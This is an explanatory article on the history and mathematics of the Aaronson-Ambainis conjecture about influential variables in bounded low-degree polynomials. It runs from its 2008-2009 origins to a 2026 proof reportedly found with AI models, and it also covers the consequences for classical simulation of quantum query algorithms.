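# The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture: its history from 2008 to the proof of 2026

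## What does the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture say?

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a statement about polynomials whose variables are bits. Roughly, if such a polynomial has low degree, always takes values between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, then at least one of its variables has a noticeable effect on its value. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, two theorists of quantum computing, posed it in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009) because it would limit what quantum computers can gain on typical inputs. In November 2026 David Turturean published *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, which gives a proof that AI models had found at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI).

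### Polynomials on strings of bits

A function p assigns a real number to each of the 2^n strings of n bits, x = (x1, ..., xn), where each bit is 0 or 1. Every such function can be written as a polynomial in the bits. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, no bit needs a power higher than 1, so the polynomial is a sum of terms, each a number times a product of some of the bits. For example, the function "x1 or x2" is x1 + x2 - x1x2, which equals 0 when both bits are 0 and 1 otherwise.

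The degree d is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term, so "x1 or x2" has degree 2. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Physical Superintelligence, 2026) compares the polynomial to a dial wired to n on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds its own fixed amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all the switches in the group are on. There may be a trillion switches even when d is only 2.

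A polynomial is bounded if its value lies between 0 and 1 on every string of bits. Its values at other inputs, such as x1 = 7, don't matter. Probabilities that depend on a string of bits are the natural examples. A Boolean-valued function is the special case that takes only the values 0 and 1.

The conjecture uses two averages. The first is the variance, Var(p), which measures how far p is from being constant. It is the average squared distance between p(x) and the mean of p when x is chosen uniformly at random. For a bounded polynomial, the variance is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only if p equals 0 on half the strings and 1 on the other half.

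The influence of bit i measures how much that one bit matters:

Inf_i(p) = the average over all x of (p(x) - p(x with bit i flipped))^2.

The influence of bit i is 0 if p does not depend on that bit, and 1 if flipping the bit always switches the value of p between 0 and 1.

The announcement from Physical Superintelligence has a four-bit example that is small enough to work out by hand:

p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x4 + 0.2x1x2 + 0.1x3.

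The polynomial has degree 2, and it is bounded because its values run from 0.1 to 0.9. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so bit 4 has influence 0.25. Flipping bit 3 always changes the value by 0.1, so bit 3 has influence 0.01. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2 when bit 2 is on, which is half the time, and otherwise does nothing, so bit 1's influence is the average of 0.04 and 0, or 0.02. By symmetry, bit 2 also has influence 0.02.

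The three non-constant terms share no bits, so the polynomial's variance is the sum of their variances. A random bit has variance 1/4, so 0.5x4 contributes 0.25 × 1/4 = 0.0625 and 0.1x3 contributes 0.0025. The product x1x2 equals 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 3/16 and 0.2x1x2 contributes 0.04 × 3/16 = 0.0075. The total is 0.0725, and 86 percent of it comes from bit 4. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson describes an influential variable as one that "explains" a non-negligible fraction of the polynomial's variance, as bit 4 does here.

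### The exact statement

Aaronson and Ambainis gave their conjecture the title "Bounded Polynomials Have Influential Variables". Let p be a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 on all strings of n bits, and suppose that its variance is at least some ε > 0. Then there is a bit i with

Inf_i(p) ≥ (ε/d)^O(1).

The O(1) stands for a constant exponent C such that every non-constant bounded polynomial has a variable of influence at least (Var(p)/d)^C. The same C must work for every polynomial, every degree and every n. The bound needs no constant factor in front because Var(p)/d is at most 1/4, so a slightly larger exponent absorbs any such factor. Turturean proved the statement with C = 7. This result is a simplified form of a somewhat better bound, roughly 0.0025 × Var(p)^(5/2)/d^6.

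For the four-bit example, (0.0725/2)^7 is about 8 × 10^-11, while the largest influence is 0.25, about three billion times larger. The better bound gives only about 6 × 10^-8, so neither bound is useful for a polynomial on four bits.

It is also much worse than what an elementary argument gives. The Poincaré inequality, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derive in a few lines, implies that the influences of all n bits add up to at least 4Var(p), so some bit has influence at least 4Var(p)/n. In the example this is 0.0725, within a factor of four of the true value.

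The elementary bound has n in the denominator, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows. For a polynomial of degree 2 and variance 0.0725 that depends on a trillion bits, the Poincaré inequality guarantees an influence of only 3 × 10^-13, whereas (Var(p)/d)^7 is 8 × 10^-11, the same as for four bits. The two bounds are equal at about 3.5 billion bits, and beyond that the elementary one is weaker. The theorem's advantage is that its bound does not depend on n. This makes it useful for quantum computing, where the input can be exponentially long and a bound that shrinks with its length is no help.

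### Why variance and degree both appear

The conjecture's guarantee of an influential bit has to depend on the variance as well as the degree. The average of the bits, p = (x1 + ... + xn)/n, shows why. It is bounded and has degree 1, yet flipping a bit changes it by only 1/n, so every influence is 1/n^2, which falls below any fixed positive bound as n grows. The average is not a counterexample to the conjecture because its variance is small too. On a long random string about half the bits are 1, so p is nearly always close to 1/2, and its variance is 1/(4n).

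For degree 1, the full conjecture can be proved in a few lines. Let p = c0 + c1x1 + ... + cnxn. The highest and lowest values of p differ by |c1| + ... + |cn|, and since p is bounded, this sum is at most 1. The variance is a quarter of the sum of the squares of c1, ..., cn. That sum of squares is at most the largest |ci| times the sum of all the |ci|, so the variance is at most a quarter of the largest |ci|. Some |ci| is therefore at least 4Var(p), and the corresponding bit has influence at least 16Var(p)^2. The average of n bits meets this bound exactly, so the conjecture would be false with any exponent on the variance below 2.

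The argument has to use boundedness. Dividing the sum of the bits by √n instead of n gives a function whose variance is 1/4 for every n, while its influences fall to 1/n. This function takes values as large as √n, so the conjecture does not apply to it. The argument also fails for degree 2 and higher, because positive and negative terms can then partly cancel on every string, and the coefficients of a bounded polynomial may add up, in absolute value, to far more than 1.

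The majority function shows why the conjecture's bound must depend on the degree. Let n be odd, and let p equal 1 if more than half of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The variance is 1/4, the largest possible, for every n. Flipping one bit changes the outcome only if the other n - 1 bits are tied, which happens with probability close to √(2/(πn)), or about 0.08 for 101 bits and 0.0008 for a million. Every influence therefore goes to zero as n grows, while the variance stays the same.

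What grows in the meantime is the degree. The majority of three bits is x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 - 2x1x2x3, of degree 3, and in general the majority of an odd number n of bits has degree n. A simple fact explains why the degree could not have stayed small. Aaronson and Ambainis include a short proof that the influences of a bounded polynomial add up to at most its degree. For majority there are n influences of about 0.8/√n each, so they add up to about 0.8√n, and the degree must be at least that large. (High degree does not by itself make influences small. The parity of n bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd, also has degree n, and each of its bits has influence 1.)

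### Different conventions for influence

Definitions of influence differ by a factor of 4 between some papers. Much of the literature writes bits as -1 and 1 and halves the difference before squaring it, which makes the influence a quarter of the value above. Under that definition, bit 4 in the example would have influence 0.0625.

Turturean states the main theorem in this style, for functions with values between -1 and 1. Replacing p by 1 - 2p turns a function with values in [0,1] into one of these. This doubles every difference, but the halving cancels the doubling, so the influences stay the same while the variance becomes four times as large. Because the variance enters to the power 5/2, and 4^(5/2) = 32, the constant in the theorem is about 0.00008 in one convention and 0.0025 in the other. The choice of convention doesn't affect the exponents or the truth of the conjecture.

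Some statements of the conjecture, including Aaronson's, use the absolute change instead of its square. This is called the L1 influence, and for bit 4 it is 0.5. For a bounded polynomial, the ordinary influence lies between the square of the L1 influence and the L1 influence itself. Aaronson and Ambainis used this to show that the two versions of the conjecture are equivalent, apart from the exponent.

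### The conjecture about polynomials and the one about quantum algorithms

The conjecture described so far doesn't involve quantum computers, but people sometimes also use the name "Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture" for an older one that does.

The conjecture compares quantum and classical algorithms by the number of queries they make to their input. A classical query reads one bit, while a quantum query can range over many positions in superposition. Suppose that a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits and then answers yes or no. Its acceptance probability on a string is the probability that it answers yes. According to the simulation conjecture, for all positive ε and δ, a deterministic classical algorithm can estimate this probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the strings, using a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

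Aaronson and Ambainis describe the simulation conjecture as folklore, but they showed that it follows from the polynomial conjecture, because the acceptance probability of a T-query quantum algorithm is a bounded polynomial of degree at most 2T. They did not show the converse. A bounded polynomial need not come from a fast quantum algorithm, so as far as anyone knew, the simulation conjecture could have been true even if the polynomial conjecture was false. The proof of the polynomial conjecture therefore establishes both.

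The name "Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture" still refers to different statements in different papers. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, uses it for the statement about polynomials. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, use it for an equivalent form of the simulation conjecture, and call the statement about polynomials the "bounded-polynomial influence conjecture". Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, use it only for the statement about polynomials and call the claim about algorithms the "simulation conjecture", which is less confusing.

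## Where did the conjecture come from?

The conjecture came from a question that two complexity theorists asked in 1998 about quantum computers and random data. About ten years later, Aaronson connected that question to polynomials.

### The question of Fortnow and Rogers

In 1998 Lance Fortnow and John Rogers, in *Complexity Limitations on Quantum Computation*, asked whether quantum computers are still more powerful than ordinary ones when both can consult a random oracle. An oracle is a black box that answers yes-or-no questions in a single step. A random oracle's answers are fixed in advance by coin flips, so every algorithm that consults it gets the same answers.

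The question is about P, the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, and BQP, the class that a quantum computer can solve that quickly with a small chance of error. Proving outright that BQP is larger than P would also separate P from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knew how to do that. Researchers therefore compared the classes when both kinds of computer can query an oracle. In the early 1990s Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found an oracle that gives quantum computers an advantage, but they had designed it for that purpose, and it was unclear whether a random oracle would do the same.

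Fortnow and Rogers came to the question from cryptography. Daniel Simon had asked whether quantum computers must be more powerful than classical ones if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Fortnow and Rogers constructed an oracle relative to which one-way functions exist and P still equals BQP, so no proof that works relative to every oracle can answer Simon's question with a yes. But their functions only had to be hard to invert in the worst case, and cryptography needs functions that are hard to invert on a large fraction of inputs. A random oracle provides such functions. If P equals BQP relative to a random oracle, then there is an oracle relative to which cryptographic one-way functions exist and quantum computers have no advantage.

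Fortnow and Rogers also saw an obstacle to proving that P equals BQP relative to a random oracle. If the two are equal, then an ordinary computer that can flip coins can quickly solve every problem in BQP, including factoring large numbers, with no oracle, roughly because it can make up the random answers itself. Fortnow and Rogers therefore suggested proving the equality under an assumption such as P = PSPACE. Such a proof would mean that nobody can separate P from BQP relative to a random oracle without first separating P from PSPACE. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* still listed the question as unsolved in August 2026.

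### From oracles to queries

The question was one of the first problems Aaronson worked on in quantum computing, around 1999. A simpler version ignores computing time and counts only queries. A polynomial-time algorithm can make only polynomially many queries to an oracle, even though the oracle's answers form an exponentially long string. The simulation conjecture is that classical algorithms can imitate quantum ones on most strings. If it holds, a random oracle gives quantum computers no large advantage in queries. Aaronson and Ambainis say they had known about this conjecture since roughly 1999.

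A similar theorem already existed for algorithms that must be right on every string. In 1998 Robert Beals, Harry Buhrman, Richard Cleve, Michele Mosca and Ronald de Wolf showed that if a quantum algorithm computes a Boolean-valued function with T queries, a classical algorithm can compute it with at most about T^6. Later work lowered the power to 4, which is the best possible, according to Aaronson (2022), in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*

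That theorem doesn't settle the simulation conjecture, because it applies only to quantum algorithms that output yes with probability either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3 on every string. A quantum algorithm can also output yes with probability 1/2 on most strings, and then it doesn't compute a Boolean-valued function. The simulation conjecture covers these algorithms too, but allows the classical algorithm to fail on a small fraction of strings.

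Aaronson could not prove or refute it. In July 2005, his *Ten Semi-Grand Challenges for Quantum Computing Theory* (Aaronson 2005) listed problems on which some progress should almost certainly be possible within five or six years. The fifth challenge, "Beyond Shor and Grover", is to determine whether fundamentally new quantum algorithms remain to be discovered. Its examples include two questions that later became the halves of his paper with Ambainis. One is whether quantum computers can be superpolynomially faster on problems that don't depend on the order or the names of the data. The other is whether some fast quantum algorithm has no fast classical simulation even on most oracle strings.

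### 2008 or 2009?

Around 2008 Aaronson noticed that a conjecture about influences would settle the second question, because the acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm is a bounded polynomial of low degree. On 5 August 2008 Aaronson gave a half-hour lecture at a workshop in Banff, Canada. The programme, BIRS's *Analytic Tools in Computational Complexity* (2008), lists the lecture as "How to solve longstanding open problems in quantum computing using only Fourier analysis". The lecture has no abstract, but its title fits the idea that Aaronson dates to that year.

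Fourier analysis here means writing a function on bit strings as a weighted sum of parities. By 2008 it had become an essential tool in complexity theory, as the blog post *Analysis in Complexity* (2008) noted during the workshop. The other speakers included Ryan O'Donnell and Guy Kindler, specialists in the method who later tried to prove the conjecture.

Aaronson's list *Talks* also includes a lecture called "On the Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups", given at Berkeley on 21 April 2009. The preprint by Aaronson and Ambainis followed in November 2009. A conference version appeared in 2011 at Innovations in Computer Science, and the journal *Theory of Computing* published the final version in 2014.

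Sources give different dates for the conjecture. In the title of his 2019 blog post, Aaronson counts from 2008, when he had the idea. In his 2026 post on the proof, he says that he and Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009, the year of the preprint. Some sources date their joint paper to 2011, the year of the conference version.

The paper originally stated the conjecture with L1 influences. Artūrs Bačkurs then found a gap in the proof that the conjecture implies the quantum claim. The proof needed the influences of all the bits to add up to at most a fixed power of the degree d, which nobody had proved for L1 influences. Aaronson and Ambainis fixed the proof by switching to an equivalent version of the conjecture with ordinary influences, for which the bound was already known. In 2013 Bačkurs and Mohammad Bavarian showed that the L1 influences add up to at most about d^3 log d, so the original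 proof could be repaired too.

### What "structure" means

The title of the joint paper refers to a pattern in the known quantum algorithms. Those with exponential speedups work only on inputs that satisfy a strict promise, a guarantee that the input belongs to a restricted set.

In Simon's problem, for example, a black box computes a function f from n-bit strings to n-bit strings. The promise is that, for some hidden string s that is not all zeros, two different inputs give the same output exactly when flipping the bits where s has a 1 turns one input into the other. The task is to find s. A classical algorithm needs about 2^(n/2) queries, while Simon's quantum algorithm needs about n.

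Shor's factoring algorithm relies on a similar promise, that a very long sequence of numbers repeats with some unknown period. A random sequence almost never repeats like this. If a sequence of a million numbers has period 1,000, the first 1,000 entries determine the other 999,000.

Searching an unsorted list is the standard example of a problem without structure. Given N bits, the task is to find out whether any of them is 1. A classical algorithm has to read about N bits, while Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs about √N queries, or roughly 1,000 for a list of a million. This speedup is useful but only quadratic, and no quantum algorithm can do better. Quantum computers reduce the number of queries by at most a constant factor when computing the parity or the majority of N bits.

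Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to generalize these examples into a theorem that, without structure, quantum computers can save at most a polynomial factor in queries. They first had to define "without structure", and the paper gives two definitions. One requires the problem to be symmetric, and the other requires a sizeable share of all possible inputs to satisfy the promise.

### The half they proved

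The symmetric version goes back to John Watrous, who conjectured in 2002 that quantum computers have at most a polynomial advantage on permutation-invariant problems. The input to such a problem is a list of N numbers, and the answer stays the same if someone shuffles the list or consistently renames its numbers.

The collision problem is the standard example. The task is to tell whether every number in a list of N numbers appears once or every number appears twice, given the promise that one of these is true. The best classical algorithm uses about √N queries, since a random sample of that size is likely to contain a repeated number if there are any. The best quantum algorithm uses about N^(1/3). For a list of a million numbers, that is roughly 1,000 classical queries and 100 quantum ones. Aaronson proved in 2002 that a quantum algorithm needs at least about N^(1/5) queries, and then, with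 Yaoyun Shi, raised this bound to N^(1/3).

Aaronson had told Ambainis about Watrous's more general conjecture, and around 2008 Ambainis made the main advance on it. The resulting theorem is that if a quantum algorithm solves a permutation-invariant problem with Q queries, a randomized classical algorithm can solve it with at most about Q^7 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The coin flips are necessary. Suppose the input is a string of N bits which are either all equal or half zeros and half ones. A classical algorithm that reads a few bits at random will almost certainly distinguish the two cases, but one without randomness may have to read more than half of the string.

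The proof starts from the fact that only the multiplicities matter, meaning how often the most common number appears, how often the next most common appears, and so on. A classical algorithm can estimate these by sampling, and the number of samples it needs depends on a precision parameter T. If T is lowered until the algorithm just fails, there must be two sets of multiplicities that are almost indistinguishable by sampling, although the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other.

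The authors then show that a quantum algorithm also has trouble telling these two apart. They turn the first set of multiplicities into the second through a chain of small steps, each of which makes some numbers in the list rarer and others more common. An algorithm that can distinguish the two ends must notice at least one of the steps. There are two reasons why a step can be hard to notice:

- If the step changes only d of the N entries, finding the change is like searching an unsorted list, and takes at least about √(N/d) queries.
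- If the step changes the multiplicities of many different numbers, noticing it is at least as hard as a problem called set equality, which asks whether two lists without repeats contain the same numbers or have none in common.

Together these bounds show that the quantum algorithm needs at least about T^(1/5) queries. The sampling algorithm needs about T^(7/5) queries, the seventh power of that lower bound.

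An earlier version of the paper had the ninth power because it used a weaker bound for set equality, about N^(1/5). With that bound, the same calculation gives T^(1/7) quantum queries against T^(9/7) classical ones. Aaronson and Ambainis challenged others to improve the bound, and Mark Zhandry raised it to N^(1/3), which is optimal. André Chailloux later replaced the seventh power with the third, using only the symmetry under shuffling, as Aaronson notes in the 2022 survey. Aaronson and Ambainis had guessed that the right power is 2, as in Grover's algorithm.

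### Why the claim says "on most inputs"

The second half of the paper is about mild promises. Quantum computers can have more than a polynomial advantage on a problem even if a sizeable share of all strings satisfies its promise. One example is a variant of Simon's problem. Aaronson and Ambainis credit it to Buhrman, Fortnow, Ilan Newman and Hein Röhrig, who had studied it in property testing, where the task is to tell objects that have some property from objects that are far from having it.

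Writing all 2^n outputs of the function f one after another turns Simon's problem into a question about a string of N = n × 2^n bits. The answer is yes if the string encodes a function with a hidden s, and no if at least N/10 of its bits would have to change for it to encode one. The promise excludes only the strings in between, which don't encode such a function but would after changing fewer than N/10 bits.

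The promise leaves out at most about 2^(0.97N) of the 2^N possible strings. The hidden s and the outputs on half of the inputs determine a Simon function, so there are fewer than 2^(N/2 + n) Simon functions. At most about 2^(0.47N) strings lie within N/10 flips of each one. Multiplying the two numbers gives the bound, since n is negligible next to N. The excluded share is therefore at most about 2^(-0.03N). For n = 50, that is a decimal with more than 10 trillion zeros after the point.

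The promise is very mild, yet the quantum advantage is still exponential. A quantum algorithm needs on the order of log N queries, while a classical one needs at least about √(N/log N). For n = 50, that is roughly 50 quantum queries compared with 30 million classical ones, up to constant factors.

But the classical algorithm needs so many queries only because it has to be right on every string that satisfies the promise. Simon functions are very rare among these strings. An algorithm that always answers no, without reading any bits, is right on almost every input, so the quantum advantage comes entirely from the tiny minority that remains.

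Aaronson and Ambainis therefore conjectured instead that if a quantum algorithm solves a problem with few queries, and the promise holds for a sizeable share of all strings, then a classical algorithm can solve it with few queries on most of the strings that satisfy the promise. They proved that this is equivalent to the simulation conjecture.

One direction of the equivalence has a short proof. On inputs that satisfy the promise, the quantum algorithm outputs yes with probability at least 2/3 if the correct answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. Estimating that probability to within 1/7 is enough to tell the two cases apart. The simulation conjecture provides such an estimate on all but a small fraction of strings. Since a sizeable share of all strings satisfy the promise, the estimate can fail on only a small fraction of those that do.

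In the other direction, the proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into k equal intervals. Each interval defines a problem, which is to decide whether the acceptance probability is at most the lower end or at least the upper end, given the promise that it isn't strictly in between. Each string violates at most one of these promises, so at least k − 1 of the k problems have a mild promise, and a classical algorithm can solve those on most strings. Together, the answers to the k problems show roughly where the acceptance probability lies, even if two of them are wrong.

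### Early evidence and reception

The first half of the paper proved a theorem, but the second showed only that the simulation conjecture would follow from the new conjecture about polynomials. The reviewers pointed out that this replaced one unsolved problem with another. In 2019 Aaronson agreed that the second half was clearly the weaker one. In the paper, he and Ambainis call this part exploratory and say they hoped it would inspire further work.

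Aaronson and Ambainis had reasons to believe the conjecture. A 2005 theorem by O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio gives a similar result for decision trees, which are classical query algorithms. A 2006 theorem by Irit Dinur, Ehud Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell guarantees an influential variable in every bounded polynomial, but with a bound that shrinks exponentially as the degree grows. Neither theorem implies the conjecture, because the first covers only Boolean-valued functions and the exponential loss in the second is too large for a polynomial simulation. Aaronson and Ambainis also reported that every expert in Fourier analysis they had asked was confident the conjecture was true.

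The weaker half attracted far more attention than Aaronson and Ambainis had expected. O'Donnell, Kindler and many others tried to prove the conjecture. Aaronson also persuaded the mathematician Terence Tao to spend an hour or two on it during a visit to the University of California, Los Angeles.

The conjecture probably attracted more researchers because its statement doesn't mention quantum computers. *Analysis on the hypercube with applications to quantum computing*, an American Institute of Mathematics workshop for analysts, presented it as a problem that people could start on without knowing any computer science. In 2026, Aaronson wrote that some experts and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture, and that some people who worked on it hardly cared about the quantum application.

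## What does the conjecture imply about quantum computers?

The conjecture's main consequence is that classical algorithms can simulate quantum ones on most inputs with at most polynomially more queries. Aaronson and Ambainis derived this from the conjecture, a statement about polynomials, by a fairly short argument. The argument combines a 1998 result about quantum algorithms with a classical procedure that reads influential bits one at a time.

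### From a quantum algorithm to a polynomial

Beals, Buhrman and colleagues found the link between queries and degree in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*. The state of a quantum computer is a list of complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each configuration a measurement could find. The probability of finding a configuration is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In a query algorithm, a configuration consists of a position i in the input, an answer bit and the contents of the rest of the memory.

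Before the first query, the amplitudes don't depend on the input, so as polynomials in the input bits they have degree 0. A query flips the answer bit in every configuration whose position holds a 1. Take two configurations that differ only in the answer bit, with amplitude α for answer bit 0 and β for answer bit 1. After the query, the amplitude for answer bit 0 is

(1 - xi)α + xiβ,

which equals α if xi = 0 and β if xi = 1. A query therefore raises the degree by at most 1. Between queries, the computer can only replace the amplitudes with fixed linear combinations of them, which doesn't raise the degree at all. After T queries, every amplitude has degree at most T.

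The acceptance probability is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes for the answer yes, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. It is also bounded, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 on every string of bits.

For example, a classical algorithm has to read both of two bits to compute their parity, but a quantum algorithm needs only one query. It starts with positions 1 and 2 in equal superposition and prepares the answer bit so that the query multiplies the amplitude of position i by 1 - 2xi, which is 1 or -1. A final step subtracts one amplitude from the other, so the amplitude of the answer yes becomes x2 - x1. Since each bit is its own square, squaring this amplitude gives x1 + x2 - 2x1x2, which is the parity of the two bits. This polynomial has degree 2, twice the number of queries.

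The argument doesn't depend on the input's length, so the degree is at most 2T even if the input is exponentially long. Beals and colleagues also point out that they only needed the steps between queries to be linear. Quantum mechanics also requires those steps to preserve total probability, so the polynomial keeps only part of the information about the algorithm.

### The classical imitation

Suppose that a quantum algorithm makes T queries and has acceptance probability p. A classical algorithm is supposed to estimate p(x) to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the strings x. The description of the quantum algorithm determines p, so calculations with p cost no queries. Only the bits of x are unknown. The classical algorithm repeats two steps:

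1. Compute the variance of the current polynomial. If it is at most ε²δ/2, output the polynomial's mean and stop.
2. Otherwise, read the bit with the largest influence and substitute its value into the polynomial.

Substituting a value leaves a polynomial with one fewer variable. It is still bounded and has degree at most 2T, so the conjecture applies again and provides the next influential bit.

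By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance v differs from its mean by more than ε with probability at most v/ε². When the algorithm stops, v is at most ε²δ/2, so its estimate is off by more than ε on at most a fraction δ/2 of the strings that agree with the bits it has read.

The four-bit polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x4 + 0.2x1x2 + 0.1x3 illustrates the procedure. It is the acceptance probability of a randomized algorithm, which a quantum computer could also run. The algorithm reads bit 4 with probability 0.5, bits 1 and 2 with probability 0.2, and bit 3 with probability 0.1. It then answers yes if every bit it read is 1, and no otherwise. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it reads nothing and answers yes or no with equal probability.

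Let ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, so that the imitation stops once the variance is at most 0.01. The variance starts at 0.0725. The imitation reads bit 4, which has the largest influence, and the remaining variance is 0.0075 + 0.0025 = 0.01. It therefore stops after one query and outputs 0.2 if bit 4 is 0, or 0.7 if bit 4 is 1. This estimate is never off by more than 0.2, and it is off by more than 0.1 only if bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1.

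### Why the imitation stops

The procedure is useful only if it usually stops before reading the whole string. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that it does by tracking the total influence, which is the sum of the influences of all the bits. The total influence of a bounded polynomial is at most its degree, so it starts at no more than 2T.

Reading a bit removes its influence from the total. Each other bit's influence can rise or fall depending on the value read, but its average over the two possible values stays the same. In the four-bit example, bit 2 has influence 0.02. This rises to 0.04 if bit 1 is 1 and drops to 0 if bit 1 is 0, so the average is still 0.02.

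So each query lowers the total influence, on average, by the influence of the bit it reads. As long as the variance is above ε²δ/2, the proved form of the conjecture guarantees a bit with influence at least

w = (ε²δ/(4T))^7.

The total influence starts at no more than 2T and can't become negative, so the average number of queries is at most 2T/w. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Taking k = 2/δ, the imitation needs more than 4T/(δw) queries on at most a fraction δ/2 of the strings, and it can stop without an answer on those. The estimate may be inaccurate on a further fraction δ/2, so the total failure rate is at most δ.

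The elementary bound of 4Var(p)/n from the Poincaré inequality would not be enough here, because the same calculation would then give an upper bound of 2Tn/(ε²δ²) queries, which is more than the n needed to read the entire input.

### How many queries it takes

Inserting the value of w into 4T/(δw) gives the count that Turturean states:

(4T)^8 / (ε^14 × δ^8).

For a quantum algorithm that makes a single query, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound is 4^8 × 10^22, or about 6.6 × 10^26 classical queries. This is better than reading the whole input only if the input has more bits than that, which means an oracle with addresses of about 90 bits. Doubling T or halving δ multiplies the bound by 256, and halving ε multiplies it by 16,384.

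Much of this comes from rounding the theorem to the simple form (Var(p)/d)^7. Using the sharper bound of about 0.0025 × Var(p)^(5/2)/d^6 reduces the count to roughly 570,000 × T^7/(ε^5 × δ^3.5). For one quantum query and the same ε and δ, that is about 1.8 × 10^14 classical queries, which is still too many for a practical simulation.

The count matters because it is polynomial in T. Simon's problem takes n quantum queries or 2^(n/2) classical ones. If an advantage that large existed on typical inputs, it would contradict even the weaker count, with ε and δ equal to 0.1, for n above about 310.

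### Answers that are right on most inputs

The classical algorithm's estimate of a probability can easily be turned into an answer. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries and computes a Boolean-valued function, with a small chance of error, on all but a fraction η of the strings. A classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability to within 1/10 on all but a fraction δ of the strings, and answer yes if the estimate is at least 1/2. It is then right on all but a fraction η + δ of the strings, and the number of queries it makes is polynomial in T and 1/δ.

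Approximate classical and quantum query complexity are therefore polynomially related for every Boolean-valued function, provided that the classical algorithm may fail slightly more often than the quantum one. The T^6 theorem of Beals and colleagues, by contrast, covers algorithms that must work on every string. Aaronson and Ambainis compare the new relation to a 2002 theorem of Smyth, which answered an old question of Steven Rudich. Smyth proved, roughly, that if most inputs have small certificates (sets of bits that prove the function's value), then a classical algorithm can compute the function on most inputs with few queries.

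The version for problems with a promise is now a theorem too. If a share c of all strings satisfies the promise, and the classical algorithm may fail on a fraction α of those, then it is enough to set ε = 1/7 and δ = αc. The number of queries is at most

(4T)^8 × 7^14 / (αc)^8.

This result also quantifies the "structure" that a large speedup needs. Suppose a quantum algorithm solves a problem with T queries, while every deterministic classical algorithm that succeeds on a fraction 1 - α of the strings satisfying the promise needs at least M queries. Then at most a fraction of about 120T/(α × M^(1/8)) of all strings can satisfy the promise. If M is exponential in T, that fraction is exponentially small.

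The strings don't have to be uniformly random either. Girish, Mittal, Nehoran and Raz had shown that the conjecture for uniform strings is equivalent to versions for some other distributions. In one, each bit is independently 1 with some fixed probability, such as 1/10. In another, the string is uniformly random among those with a fixed proportion of ones. Turturean's theorem therefore implies these versions too, along with the corresponding simulations of quantum algorithms.

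### Random oracles

Fortnow and Rogers had asked about computing time, which can be long even when an algorithm makes few queries. A polynomial-time algorithm might query an oracle at any of exponentially many positions, so its acceptance probability is a polynomial in exponentially many bits. The classical simulation reads only a few of these bits, but to choose them it has to compute variances and influences, which are sums with exponentially many terms, and nobody knows how to do that quickly.

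Aaronson and Ambainis therefore assumed that P = P^#P. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as finding the number of solutions to a system of constraints. P^#P contains the problems that an ordinary computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get the answer to any counting problem in a single step. Theorists generally believe that P^#P is much larger than P. If the two were equal, an ordinary computer could evaluate the sums quickly, and the whole imitation would run in polynomial time.

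If P = P^#P, the conjecture implies that relative to a random oracle, with probability 1, every problem in BQP is also in AvgP. Aaronson and Ambainis use AvgP for the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves on all but a vanishing fraction of the inputs of each length. (Blanc and colleagues call this class HeurP, because many authors reserve the name AvgP for algorithms that never give a wrong answer.) Separating BQP from AvgP relative to a random oracle would therefore also prove that P ≠ P^#P, an unproven statement that doesn't involve oracles. Fortnow and Rogers had suggested assuming P = PSPACE, which is stronger because P^#P is contained in PSPACE.

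The simulation theorem allows failures on a small fraction of oracles, while AvgP allows failures on a small fraction of questions. The proof gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. For each question of length n, run the imitation with enough queries that it fails on less than a fraction 1/n^3 of the oracles.
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a random oracle causes failures on more than a fraction 1/n of the questions of length n is then less than 1/n^2.
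3. The numbers 1/n^2 have a finite sum. With probability 1, this many failures therefore occur for only finitely many lengths, and a program can store the correct answers for those.

The method can't easily produce an algorithm that is right on every question. There are 2^n questions of length n, so the failure rate δ for each would have to be below about 2^(-n). Since the query count has δ^8 in the denominator, this would take at least about 2^(8n) queries. Aaronson and Ambainis noted that a far stronger version of their conjecture, with an exponentially small failure rate, would extend the result from most questions to all of them. Without that stronger version, quantum computers with a random oracle could still have a large advantage on rare questions. After the proof, Blanc and colleagues still described the exact question of Fortnow and Rogers as open.

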